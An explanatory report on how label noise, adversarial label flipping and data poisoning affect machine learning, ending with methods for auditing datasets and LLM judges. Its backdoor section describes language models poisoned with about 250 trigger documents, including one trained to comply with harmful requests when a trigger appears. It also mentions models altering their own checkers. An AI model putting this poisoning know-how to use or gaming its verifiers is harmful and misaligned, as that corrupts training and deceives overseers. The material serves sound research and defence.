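Cryptographers rely on the problem's difficulty for encryption and message authentication, but no one has proved that it is hard. New attacks can weaken such assumptions. *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI company Anthropic found a possible line of attack on an important encryption technology. That attack concerns lattices rather than parity, and experts doubt that it will ever be usable.

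#### Learning from averages only

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to describe learners that can cope with random noise. In this model, the learner specifies a property of inputs and labels, such as "contains the word *invoice* and is spam", and a tolerance τ, and receives the probability of that property, accurate to within τ. It never sees individual examples. An efficient learner requests a manageable number of these probabilities and never needs extreme precision.

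Kearns proved that any such learner can be converted into an efficient one for random noise at any rate below one half. The conversion works because noise distorts averages in a predictable way. Suppose that a share a of all emails contain the word, a share p contain it and are truly spam, and a share q contain it and have a spam label. Then

q = (1 − η)p + η(a − p), so p = (q − ηa) / (1 − 2η).

If 30% of emails contain the word, 12% contain it and are labelled spam, and the noise rate η is 20%, then the share that contain it and are actually spam is (0.12 − 0.06)/0.6, or 10%. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling error, so the amount of data needed again grows with 1/(1 − 2η)².

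Most classical learning algorithms have a version that uses only such averages. Servedio's survey includes among them an algorithm for halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Parity is an exception because any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. The answer to any one query is therefore nearly the same for almost all of the 2^n possible rules. Kearns used this to prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn parity. Gaussian elimination avoids the problem by using the exact labels of individual examples, so it fails when some of those labels are wrong.

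#### Halfspaces under Massart noise

The correction above assumes that the noise rate is the same for every input. Under Massart noise, the rate varies from input to input in a way the learner does not know, but stays below a bound η. This variation would not put a learner with unlimited computing time at a disadvantage. Diochnos shows that minimising disagreements is statistically no harder under malicious classification noise, which includes Massart noise, than under random noise.

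Variation in the error rate makes a large difference to efficient learners. Under Massart noise, each example has its own chance of a wrong label, up to a limit η. In 2019, Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found the first efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces under this noise that works for any distribution of inputs. It guarantees a rule that disagrees with at most slightly more than a share η of the labels. The true rule may do much better, because it disagrees only with the labels that are wrong. If 5% of emails have a 30% chance of a wrong label and the rest have none, the true rule disagrees with 1.5% of the labels, but the algorithm guarantees only that its rule disagrees with at most about 30%.

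Later work by Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, and by Rajai Nasser and Stefan Tiegel, showed that efficient statistical query algorithms cannot improve much on this guarantee in general, even when very few labels are wrong. Removing some of the errors can make learning harder because uniform errors can be subtracted from an average, while errors that vary with the input can look like part of the pattern. These limits concern the worst possible distributions. When the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, efficient algorithms can get close to the best possible rule.

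### Learners that act on single examples

Averaging also fails if one example is enough to change the rule permanently. Suppose an email counts as phishing only if it comes from an unknown sender, contains a link and asks for a password. Servedio describes a simple learner for such conjunctions that starts with every possible condition and deletes any that fails on a positive example. With correct labels, it never deletes a condition that belongs to the true rule.

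Some learners find a rule for phishing by starting with many conditions and deleting any that a phishing example fails to meet. One wrong label can make such a learner delete a correct condition. If an annotator wrongly marks a colleague's email as phishing, the learner deletes "unknown sender", and no later example can restore it. More data makes this more likely. If 1% of emails come from known senders and are wrongly labelled as phishing, the chance that the learner still has the condition after 500 emails is less than 1%.

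Angluin and Laird's version for noisy labels counts each condition's failures before deleting any conditions. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that 40% of emails come from known senders, none of which are really phishing. Noise alone should then produce contradictions to the condition "the sender is unknown" in about 4% of all emails. An unnecessary condition, "written in English", also fails for 40% of emails, but a quarter of those, or 10% of all mail, are truly phishing. Its share of contradictions is therefore 4% + 0.8 × 10%, or 12%. With 10,000 emails, sampling error is a few tenths of a percentage point, so the difference between 4% and 12% is easy to detect, and the learner keeps the first condition and deletes the second.

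#### When memorising wrong labels does harm

A neural network can memorise single examples instead of averaging over them. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that standard image networks could fit a training set perfectly even after random labels had replaced all the real ones. Such a network has learned nothing that applies to new images. The result convinced many researchers that a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence of learning, but it did not settle how much harm memorisation does when most labels are correct.

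The harm from memorising a wrong label depends on how much that label affects the answers for other inputs. A nearest-neighbour rule memorises every label and gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, it gets about 20% of new inputs wrong, even if similar inputs always share a true class. A majority vote among the 11 nearest examples gets only about 1.2% wrong. More data does not help the single-neighbour rule, because the nearest example is closer but its label is still wrong a fifth of the time.

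Memorisation can also be almost harmless, which researchers call benign overfitting. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that linear regression can fit noisy data exactly and still predict nearly as well as possible. This requires the inputs to vary slightly in a very large number of unimportant directions. The fit to the noise then spreads over those directions and hardly affects predictions for new inputs.

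Ordinary neural networks usually fall between these two cases. In 2022, Neil Mallinar and colleagues found that when networks fit noisy training data completely, moderate noise caused a lasting loss of accuracy but not a collapse, a pattern they called "tempered" overfitting. The fine-tuning results in the previous section are compatible with this, although the fine-tuning study did not isolate memorisation as the cause. The (K − 1)/K threshold therefore describes what a learner could achieve by pooling similar examples, and a network that has memorised its labels may do worse.

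### Noise that falls unevenly

#### Unequal error rates between classes

Return to the annotator who labels 20% of spam as legitimate and 1% of legitimate mail as spam. If an email has a true probability p of being spam, the probability that it gets a spam label is

0.8p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.79p.

A learner that predicts the more common label will answer "spam" only if the chance of a spam label exceeds 50%, which here requires the email's true chance of being spam to be above 62%. With correct labels, that threshold would be 50%. If 1,000 similar emails each have a 55% chance of being spam, each has about a 44% chance of being labelled spam, so the filter marks them all as legitimate and gets about 550 wrong. Marking them all as spam would get about 450 wrong. More data makes the estimate of 44% more precise but does not move the 62% threshold.

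The filter gets clear cases right as long as both error rates are below one half. If the annotator missed 60% of spam, even obvious spam would get a spam label only 40% of the time, and the filter would mark every email as legitimate. The labels would still contain useful information, and a learner given the error rates could correct for them by moving its threshold.

With more than two classes, the amount of label noise that can be tolerated depends on how many wrong classes the errors are spread over. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derive a tipping point of s/(s + 1), the noise rate beyond which accuracy falls steeply when errors spread evenly over s wrong classes. For cases between the two extremes in the previous section, the tipping point is 67% if the errors in each class spread over two wrong labels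 and 83% if they spread over five, regardless of the total number of classes.

#### Errors concentrated in one region

Noise that depends on the input can do harm at much lower rates. Suppose 300 (3%) of the labels in the set of 10,000 emails are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about 15 of the hospital's 500 reminders have a wrong label, and the majority vote in that group is still correct. If all 300 errors are in the hospital's mail, 60% of its labels are wrong, and the filter marks every reminder as spam, which raises its true error from zero to 5%. Collecting twice as much mail from the same source would give 600 wrong labels on 1,000 reminders, so the filter would make the same mistake with more confidence. Asking several annotators about each email does not help either if they all misread the reminders in the same way.

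Oyen and colleagues tested the effect of concentrating label errors on certain inputs. They used artificial data with up to ten classes, a small neural network and 100 training examples per class. When the noise was uniform, accuracy held up until close to the tipping point, as in the earlier experiments. They then tried five patterns in which the chance of a label being flipped depended on the input. In the most harmful pattern, the flips fell mainly on the clearest examples, those furthest from any class boundary, and changed each label to the most plausible wrong class. Accuracy dropped significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%.

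Clustered errors on clear examples do more harm than errors on ambiguous ones. Near a boundary the classes already overlap, so errors there can only shift the boundary a little. A cluster of errors far from any boundary can create a new one, and the learner then gets a whole region of easy inputs wrong. People tend to make mistakes on ambiguous cases, but an annotator with a fixed habit, such as marking every hospital reminder as spam, produces clustered errors on clear ones.

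The experiment used simple data with known class probabilities, so its exact figures may not carry over to real datasets, but it shows that the noise rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm the noise does. Oyen and colleagues also found that recent training methods designed for noisy labels lost accuracy when the noise depended on the input. Many tests of such methods add only uniform or class-dependent noise, so they are likely to overstate how well the methods work on labels with concentrated errors.

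## What the same number of chosen errors can do

In the cases so far, chance or an annotator's habit concentrated label errors on one kind of input. An adversary can do this on purpose. Theorists have worked out how many wrong labels it takes to mislead a learner, and the number depends on how much control the adversary has over where the errors fall.

### A limit that more data cannot remove

Under malicious noise, an adversary can fill a randomly chosen set of the dataset's rows however it likes. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For ε = 5%, that rate is about 4.8%. The limit applies however much data and computing time the learner has. Diochnos gives a short proof that needs only two inputs, and the email example can illustrate it.

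Suppose that 95% of mail comes from colleagues and 5% from the hospital, and that only two candidate rules remain. Both mark colleagues' mail as legitimate, but the first marks the hospital's mail as legitimate and the second marks it as spam. A learner that picks the wrong rule has an error of exactly 5%, which misses the target of an error below 5%.

Whenever the adversary receives a row, it inserts a hospital email with the wrong label. An honest hospital email then appears with probability (1 − η)ε and a mislabelled one with probability η. These are equal when

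(1 − η)ε = η, which means η = ε/(1 + ε).

In a set of 10,000 emails, the adversary fills about 476 rows at this rate, and the other 9,524 rows contain about 476 honest hospital emails. The data therefore contain about 476 hospital emails marked "spam" and 476 marked "legitimate". They would look the same if the hospital were a spammer, because the adversary would then insert 476 emails marked "legitimate". A learner that concludes the hospital is legitimate 98% of the time when this is true will also conclude it 98% of the time when it is false. With ten times as much data, there are about 4,762 emails of each kind, and the learner still can't tell the two cases apart.

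A higher noise rate does not help the learner either, because the adversary can fill any rows it does not need with honest examples.

The proof applies to any family containing two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, as almost every useful family does. For example, one rule might flag emails as phishing if they have an unknown sender and a link, while another flags only those that also contain a password request. The two rules agree on an email with all three features and disagree on one that lacks only the password request.

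The limit is stricter when the learner aims for higher accuracy. An error below 1% requires a noise rate below 0.99%. But with random noise, a learner with enough data can reach any accuracy at any noise rate below one half.

Just below the limit, learning is possible but can require a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between the noise rate and the limit, and d is the VC dimension of the family of rules. Halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

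The proof assumes that the learner gives a fixed answer for each input. A filter that tosses a fair coin for every hospital email gets half of them wrong whichever rule is true, so its error is 2.5% instead of 5%. Blanc and colleagues note that randomised rules can improve on the best error of fixed ones in this way. The improvement would help the hospital's patients little, because they would still lose half of their reminders.

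### When the adversary cannot pick the places

A weaker adversary can only decide whether to flip labels picked at random. This is called malicious classification noise. The computer scientist Robert Sloan proved that a sample large enough for empirical risk minimisation under random noise is also large enough under malicious classification noise.

In the proof that Diochnos presents, random noise acts first and flips the label at every place the coin has picked. If the sample is large enough, the true rule now disagrees with fewer labels than any bad rule does, with high probability. The adversary may then restore some of the flipped labels. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the true rule's count. For a bad rule, there are two cases:

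- If the bad rule is right about that input, it also loses one disagreement, and the gap between the two rules stays the same.
- If the bad rule is wrong about that input, it gains one disagreement, and the gap grows by two.

The adversary therefore cannot put a bad rule ahead, whichever labels it restores.

At 40% noise in the email example, the coin lets the adversary change about 4,000 of the 10,000 labels, including about 200 of the labels on the hospital's 500 reminders. The adversary can flip those 200 and leave all other mail correctly labelled. The other 300 reminders keep their correct labels, so the majority vote is still right. The adversary would need to flip 51 more of the reminders' labels to change the vote, but the other 3,800 labels it can change are all on mail from other senders.

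Sloan's theorem requires the true rule to be among the candidates. If it isn't, the adversary can do some harm. Suppose the best candidate is wrong on 5% of emails and a rival is wrong on a separate share q. If the adversary flips a share η of the labels where the rival is wrong and no others, the best candidate disagrees with a share 0.05 + ηq of the labels and the rival with (1 − η)q. The learner therefore picks the rival if q is below 0.05/(1 − 2η). The adversary can raise the learner's error from 5% to almost 6.25% at 10% noise, and to almost 25% at 40% noise.

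The adversaries in Sloan's theorem and in the Kearns–Li proof both act on rows picked by chance. Only the Kearns–Li adversary can also choose which inputs appear in those rows. That control causes the damage, because it lets the adversary put as many errors as it needs on the hospital.

### Half the error rate is enough

An attacker with a poisoning budget can choose which labels to change. If the attacker changes the labels of 251 of the hospital's 500 emails to "spam", only 249 correct ones remain, so empirical risk minimisation marks every reminder as spam. Changing 2.5% of all the labels thus raises the filter's true error from zero to 5%. Random flips would have to change about 4,500 labels, or 45%, to have even a 1% chance of the same result.

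An attacker who can flip slightly more than a share ε/2 of all labels can cause an error of ε. Diochnos proves this for symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many of an input's bits are 1. Inputs with the same number of 1s form a layer, and the learner in effect takes a majority vote within each layer. The attacker picks layers that together contain slightly more than a share ε of all inputs and flips just over half the labels in each, so the learner gets all of those layers wrong.

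The layers must be small for their total to come close to ε. With inputs of 10,000 bits, the largest layer contains about 0.8% of the inputs, and a budget of 3% is enough to cause an error of 5%. The attacker may have to flip up to one label more than half in each layer. A larger sample makes the attack easier because those extra flips become a negligible part of the budget.

Flipping labels takes a smaller share of the data than inserting examples (2.5% instead of 4.8%), because an inserted example only adds a wrong vote, while a flip also removes a correct one. The 251 flips therefore change the vote as much as 502 insertions would.

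| What the adversary can do | Share of the data it needs to cause a 5% error |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the flips are random | No share below 50% is enough |
| Decide whether to flip labels at random places | No share below 50% is enough |
| Replace whole examples in random rows | 4.8% |
| Flip labels at places of its choice | Just over 2.5% |

The table assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, that the learner minimises disagreements and gives fixed answers, and that data is plentiful.

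Blanc and colleagues extend the factor of two to a broad class of learners whose result, like that of a majority vote, does not change if the same input is added twice with opposite labels. They show how to convert any efficient learner of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η into one that tolerates nasty noise at just under η/2.

For other efficient learners, the gap can be much larger. Blanc and colleagues show this for uniformly random inputs, using the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). For any factor r, however large, they construct a problem that an efficient learner can solve under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner can get even 51% of answers right under nasty noise at rate η/r. The successful learner treats two copies of an input with opposite labels as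 evidence that the adversary has tampered with one of them. A nasty adversary can remove this evidence by replacing the honest copy.

There is also a limit to how much harm chosen flips can do. The true rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, which make up a share η of the data. A learner that picks the candidate rule with the fewest disagreements therefore picks one that disagrees with at most the same share. The two rules can differ on at most 2η of the sample, so with enough data the learner's true error is at most about 2η. An attacker who flips 2.5% of the labels cannot make such a learner wrong on much more than 5% of inputs, but can choose which 5%. This guarantee no longer holds if no candidate rule is perfect, or if the learner minimises a smoother loss instead of counting disagreements, and in practice both are usually true.

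### Experiments with equal numbers of flips

Support vector machines are classifiers trained to find a boundary with the widest possible margin between two classes. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of training labels flipped by an attacker with those of labels flipped at random. The attacker could change a fixed number of labels and nothing else. Finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is computationally infeasible in general, so they tested four approximate methods.

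In one test, Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier that can learn curved boundaries on 200 artificial points in two classes, which a parabola separates perfectly. With correct labels, it misclassified 2.5% of test points. After the most effective attack flipped 20 labels (10%), it misclassified 21.75%. Random flips generally did less damage in these tests on artificial data, even though they kept the most harmful of ten random draws.

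They then used five real datasets, with 500 training examples from each. Flipping a chosen 20% of the labels raised the error to almost 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes. The same number of random flips barely raised it to 30%. An error near 50% is above the 2η limit of 40%, which is possible because these learners minimise a convex loss and the real datasets need not have a perfect rule.

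Two simpler attacks, one flipping the labels of the points nearest the boundary and the other those of the points farthest from it, did little better than random flips on most of the real data. Flipping the farthest points worked well only against machines with straight boundaries. In the earlier experiment by Oyen and colleagues, errors on the clearest examples did the most harm to a small neural network. The most damaging errors evidently depend on the learner and the data, so an attacker needs to know something about both.

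*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies distributed training, in which many computers each calculate a correction to a shared model from their own examples and a server combines the corrections. An attacker controls part of the data and can flip a limited number of labels in each round of training. The attacker picks the flips that push the combined correction furthest from its honest direction. The paper proves that no other allowed set of flips would push it further in that round when the model is logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and the server averages the corrections.

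The experiments used logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits and small photographs, with results averaged over six runs. For the same number of flipped labels, chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones did. Choosing which labels to flip could reduce accuracy or make training unstable with only 5% of them changed.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also varied how much choice the attacker had. An attacker can flip 5% of all labels by controlling 5% of the data and flipping every label in it, or by controlling half the data and flipping only the most useful tenth of its labels. In a test with images of the digits 0 and 1, an attacker who controlled more data but flipped a smaller share of it often did more damage with the same number of flips.

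This is close to an experimental test of the difference between Sloan's adversary and one with a poisoning budget. With two classes, an attacker who flips every label in a randomly assigned 5% of the data cannot choose where the errors fall, so they are the same as random noise. The more data the attacker can choose from, the more damage the same number of flips can do.

### Attacks on a single class

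The attacks on support vector machines and distributed training were designed to lower accuracy in general. An attacker may instead want a particular mistake, and overall accuracy can then stay high despite the damage. Misclassifying every member of a class lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. For example, if the hospital's mail is 5% of the total, a filter that loses all of it but sorts the rest correctly is still 95% accurate.

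In *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a small neural network identified vehicles from about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. About 84% of the recordings were of cars and 2.7% of trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings, or 0.5% of the dataset, to "car". Over three runs, the trained network classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with correct labels.

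This result is less dramatic than the figure of 0.5% suggests, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks and the attacker had mislabelled 26% of them. The unchanged accuracy is hard to explain. If the network had recognised most trucks before the attack, misclassifying nearly all of them afterwards should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Either the network improved on other vehicles by the same amount, or it was already failing to recognise many trucks. Dahme reports that almost no trucks were classified as cars before the attack, but doubling or quadrupling the number of flipped labels made no clear difference afterwards. The experiment illustrates how overall accuracy can hide a failure in a small class, but it is weak evidence about how few wrong labels are needed to cause one.

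### Backdoors and the number of poisoned examples

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a mark on an image. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them the wrong label that the model should learn to produce, so the attack usually changes inputs as well as labels.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested random flips and backdoors on the same learners, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained each learner on 8,000 images. The table gives the results for handwritten digits when they altered 400 of these images (5%). For the backdoor, they added a small white square to each altered image and labelled it "0".

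| Learner | Accuracy lost with random flips | Accuracy lost with a backdoor | Test images with the square that the model classified as "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.4 points | None | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.8 points | 0.7 points | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 0.6 points | None | 100% |

The 400 random flips slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The 400 images with the square barely affected it, but gave the attacker nearly complete control over any image with the square. The results were similar for pictures of clothing, where the backdoor worked at least 96.7% of the time.

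Khan and Abusaqer picked the 400 images at random from the other nine digits. The attack succeeded because of the white square they put in the corner of each image. Ordinary digits almost never have one there, so there were hardly any correctly labelled examples to outnumber the poisoned ones. In the email example, the attacker needs 251 flips because the hospital has 500 honest emails. An attacker who invents a kind of email that no honest sender uses has no correctly labelled examples to outnumber.

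If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples needed should depend little on the amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount, which suggested that larger models might be safer.

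Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Because the attack added whole documents, it did more than flip labels.

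With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. For the largest model, 0.1% of the training text would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The placement of the gibberish mattered far more than its quantity. In the earlier experiments with GPT-2, replacing 5% of the training text with random tokens hardly changed the model's predictions on clean text. The poisoned documents contained far fewer such tokens, but these always followed the same phrase, so the model learned to associate that phrase with gibberish.

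The same pattern appeared with other backdoors and at other stages of training:

- **Switching language.** Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It needed more of them when many appeared in the same batch, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.
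- **Complying with harmful requests.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave similar results.

An attacker could plausibly insert this much text into public sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would affect about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share needed for the largest model.

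The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, so their experiments do not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. They describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples were distributed. The behaviours they tested were also simple, and a more complex one might need more poisoned examples.

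### How much the attacker has to know

One objection to these experiments is that they give the attacker knowledge that few real attackers could get. Xiao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and all the training data. In the experiments by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, the attacker can read the model's current parameters in every round.

The objection partly holds for attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The attacker has to find the labels that matter most, and simple ways of choosing them did little better than chance on support vector machines. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker with limited knowledge could train a substitute model on the available data and choose flips that harm the substitute. They expect this to work less well, but did not test it.

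The objection is much weaker for targeted attacks, and none of the three here required access to the model. To make the filter misclassify the hospital's emails, an attacker needs to know only that the filter learns from labels and roughly how many emails the hospital sends. Dahme picked the truck recordings at random. The researchers who poisoned the language models used the same documents whatever the model's size and scattered them at random through the training text.

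Access to the labels is often easier to get. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from users' reports, where anyone with an account can submit false ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi mention compromised labelling software, groups of crowd workers and dishonest employees of data suppliers.

### Which learners held up

How well a model resists random errors is a poor guide to how well it resists chosen ones. In the experiments by Khan and Abusaqer, random forests were least affected by random label flips, losing less than one percentage point of accuracy even with 20% of the labels wrong, while logistic regression lost up to seven. Yet backdoor attacks on random forests still worked every time on digits.

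Support vector machines with curved boundaries were also less robust than expected. Researchers had recommended some of them on theoretical grounds, because a small change to the data has only a limited effect on their answers. But in tests on artificial data, Xiao and colleagues found that well-chosen label flips could bend a curved boundary and cause more errors than with a straight one. The theoretical limit applies to changes in the inputs, while this attacker changed only the labels.

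In distributed training, a server can try to guard against bad corrections by taking the median of those it receives, or by discarding the most extreme values before averaging. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that their label-flipping attack still lowered the accuracy of a small neural network under both methods. It did almost as much damage as a known attack in which the attacker can send any correction. The flipped labels belong to real images, so the corrections they produce look much like honest ones. On average, the attacker's corrections were only 0.04% to 2.8% larger than those of honest participants, so a filter that rejects unusually large corrections would probably miss them.

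## How to find out which kind of error a dataset or evaluator has

We can't tell from an average error rate whether the errors will average out. A spam filter can cope with 3% of its labels being wrong if the errors are scattered, but not if they are all in one hospital's mail. To distinguish the two cases, we have to find out how the errors arise, what they depend on and whether they repeat.

### Ask how the errors arise

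It makes sense to start by asking how the labels were made, because no test of the labels alone can establish whether someone chose the errors.

| Question | What follows if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can anyone who gains from a wrong label write or change labels? | Plan for chosen errors, even if an audit finds few |
| Can that person see the input before labelling it? | They can concentrate errors on one kind of input |
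| Can they add whole examples? | They can invent inputs for which no honest examples exist |
| Can the person or model being judged adapt to the verdicts? | Even a fixed flaw can come up more and more often |

Honest annotators also make systematic errors. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases among the causes. Someone who lacks the knowledge to check a claim will probably misjudge similar claims too. Reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a chatbot's replies, often weight length or agreement with the user more heavily than factual correctness.

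*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, identifies four sources of error in automatic verifiers. The answer key may be wrong or incomplete, the software may extract the wrong part of a response as the final answer, the checker itself may be faulty, or the model may have enough access to alter the checker and so choose the errors itself.

### Re-check a random sample

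The next step is to draw items at random and compare their labels with a trusted check, such as an expert's careful reading of each email. False positives and false negatives need separate counts, because one overall error rate can hide a large difference between them. For language models used as judges, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people and the judge mark the same set of responses to estimate the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Confidence intervals should then reflect the limited size of both this set and the test set.

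The confidence interval for a verifier's false positive rate can be wide. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, an audit of 300 answers will include only about 30 wrong ones. Even if the verifier rejects all 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 wrong answers, so the audit would need about 3,000 answers.

A random audit can also miss a small cluster of errors. Suppose a pharmacy sends 50 of the 10,000 emails, all legitimate but labelled "spam". Only 0.5% of the labels are wrong, but the filter will block all of the pharmacy's mail. The chance that an audit of 300 emails finds none of these errors is 0.995^300, or about 22%.

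An audit of 300 emails finds one, two or three of the wrong labels in roughly 70% of cases. The auditor would then estimate a noise rate between 0.3% and 1%, which looks harmless because random noise at 0.5% would increase the data needed by only 2%. Doubling the audit to 600 emails cuts the chance of missing the cluster to 5%, but still finds only about three wrong labels. Checking a few emails from every sender would expose the problem immediately, but the auditor has to think of grouping the mail by sender.

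### Estimate the noise rate from the data

Under random noise, you can estimate the noise rate η without a trusted check. The true rule has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, and that disagreement equals η. As Diochnos explains, the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules therefore approaches η as the dataset grows.

The lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with the labels is an accurate estimate of the noise rate only if the true rule is among the candidates. If the best candidate is wrong on 5% of emails and the noise rate is 10%, the estimate will be 10% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. A model that memorises its training labels will disagree with none of them, so the comparison should use labels held back from training.

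Errors chosen by an attacker can make the estimated noise rate far too low. If the attacker marks all 500 hospital reminders as spam, the best-fitting rule also marks them as spam and disagrees with no labels, so the estimate is zero although 5% of the labels are wrong. If the attacker changes only 300, the best-fitting rule still marks all 500 as spam, so the 200 correct labels look like the errors. The estimate is then 2% instead of 3%.

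The estimate can also understate what an adversary could do. In the earlier example of malicious classification noise, the adversary could change 40% of the labels but flipped only 200 of the hospital's. The true rule then disagrees with just 2% of the labels, the share that are wrong, and the 40% can't be inferred from that figure.

It is more informative to compare the share of held-back labels a classifier disagrees with to the share an audit finds wrong. If every input is more likely to get a correct label than a wrong one, no classifier can be expected to disagree with a smaller share of the labels than is actually wrong. So if an audit finds 3% of labels wrong but the classifier disagrees with only 2%, the wrong label must be more common than the right one for some inputs, and the classifier has learned to predict it. However, telling 2% from 3% reliably takes an audit of more than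 1,000 items, and the classifier's ordinary mistakes can hide the gap by adding to its disagreements.

### Test what the errors depend on

An auditor can compare error rates across classes, topics, lengths, formats, authors and levels of difficulty. If all 300 wrong labels are on the hospital's emails, an audit of 300 emails will include about 15 from the hospital, about nine of them mislabelled. Under random noise, the chance that all nine errors would fall on those 15 emails is far below one in a billion. An auditor who compared only short emails with long ones would miss this pattern if the hospital sent both.

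Testing many properties also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 properties unrelated to the errors will appear related to them by chance, so any pattern needs confirming on a fresh sample.

Real label errors usually depend on more than the true class. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, used a hypothesis test to argue that noise in real datasets is unlikely to be class-conditional, meaning dependent only on the true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) tested human labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that the errors in nine of the ten classes depended significantly on features of the image. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures how much the pattern of errors varies between images of the same class, with zero meaning class-conditional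 noise.

Error rates can depend heavily on problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

A judge's errors can also depend on whose answers it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B (95% interval 0.42 to 0.64) but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B (0.03 to 0.34). Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar gap, so the gap is not peculiar to one judge. On mathematics, the difference was much smaller, and the interval for the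 difference included zero for both judges.

Ignoring such a difference can reverse a comparison. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on the biology questions. But when Fiedler corrected Gemma 4's verdicts using the same error rates for both models, Gemma 3 appeared 21.8 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Judge the same items again

Random errors rarely repeat. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of error on each verdict, two verdicts on the same item will differ 18% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time. If the verdicts never differ but a trusted check finds 10% of them wrong, the errors are systematic.

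A second judge can help show whether a repeated error comes from the first judge's habits or from the item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into effects of the item, lasting tendencies of the annotator and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. It analyses 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators reviewed the labels two months later.

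When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators or rounds of labelling. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, though this comparison is partly circular because they used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, almost all the variation was between annotators. Whether errors seem to come from hard items or from particular people therefore depends on what counts as an error.

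Repeated judging cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges share. Language models often make the same mistakes, and according to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent judges would.

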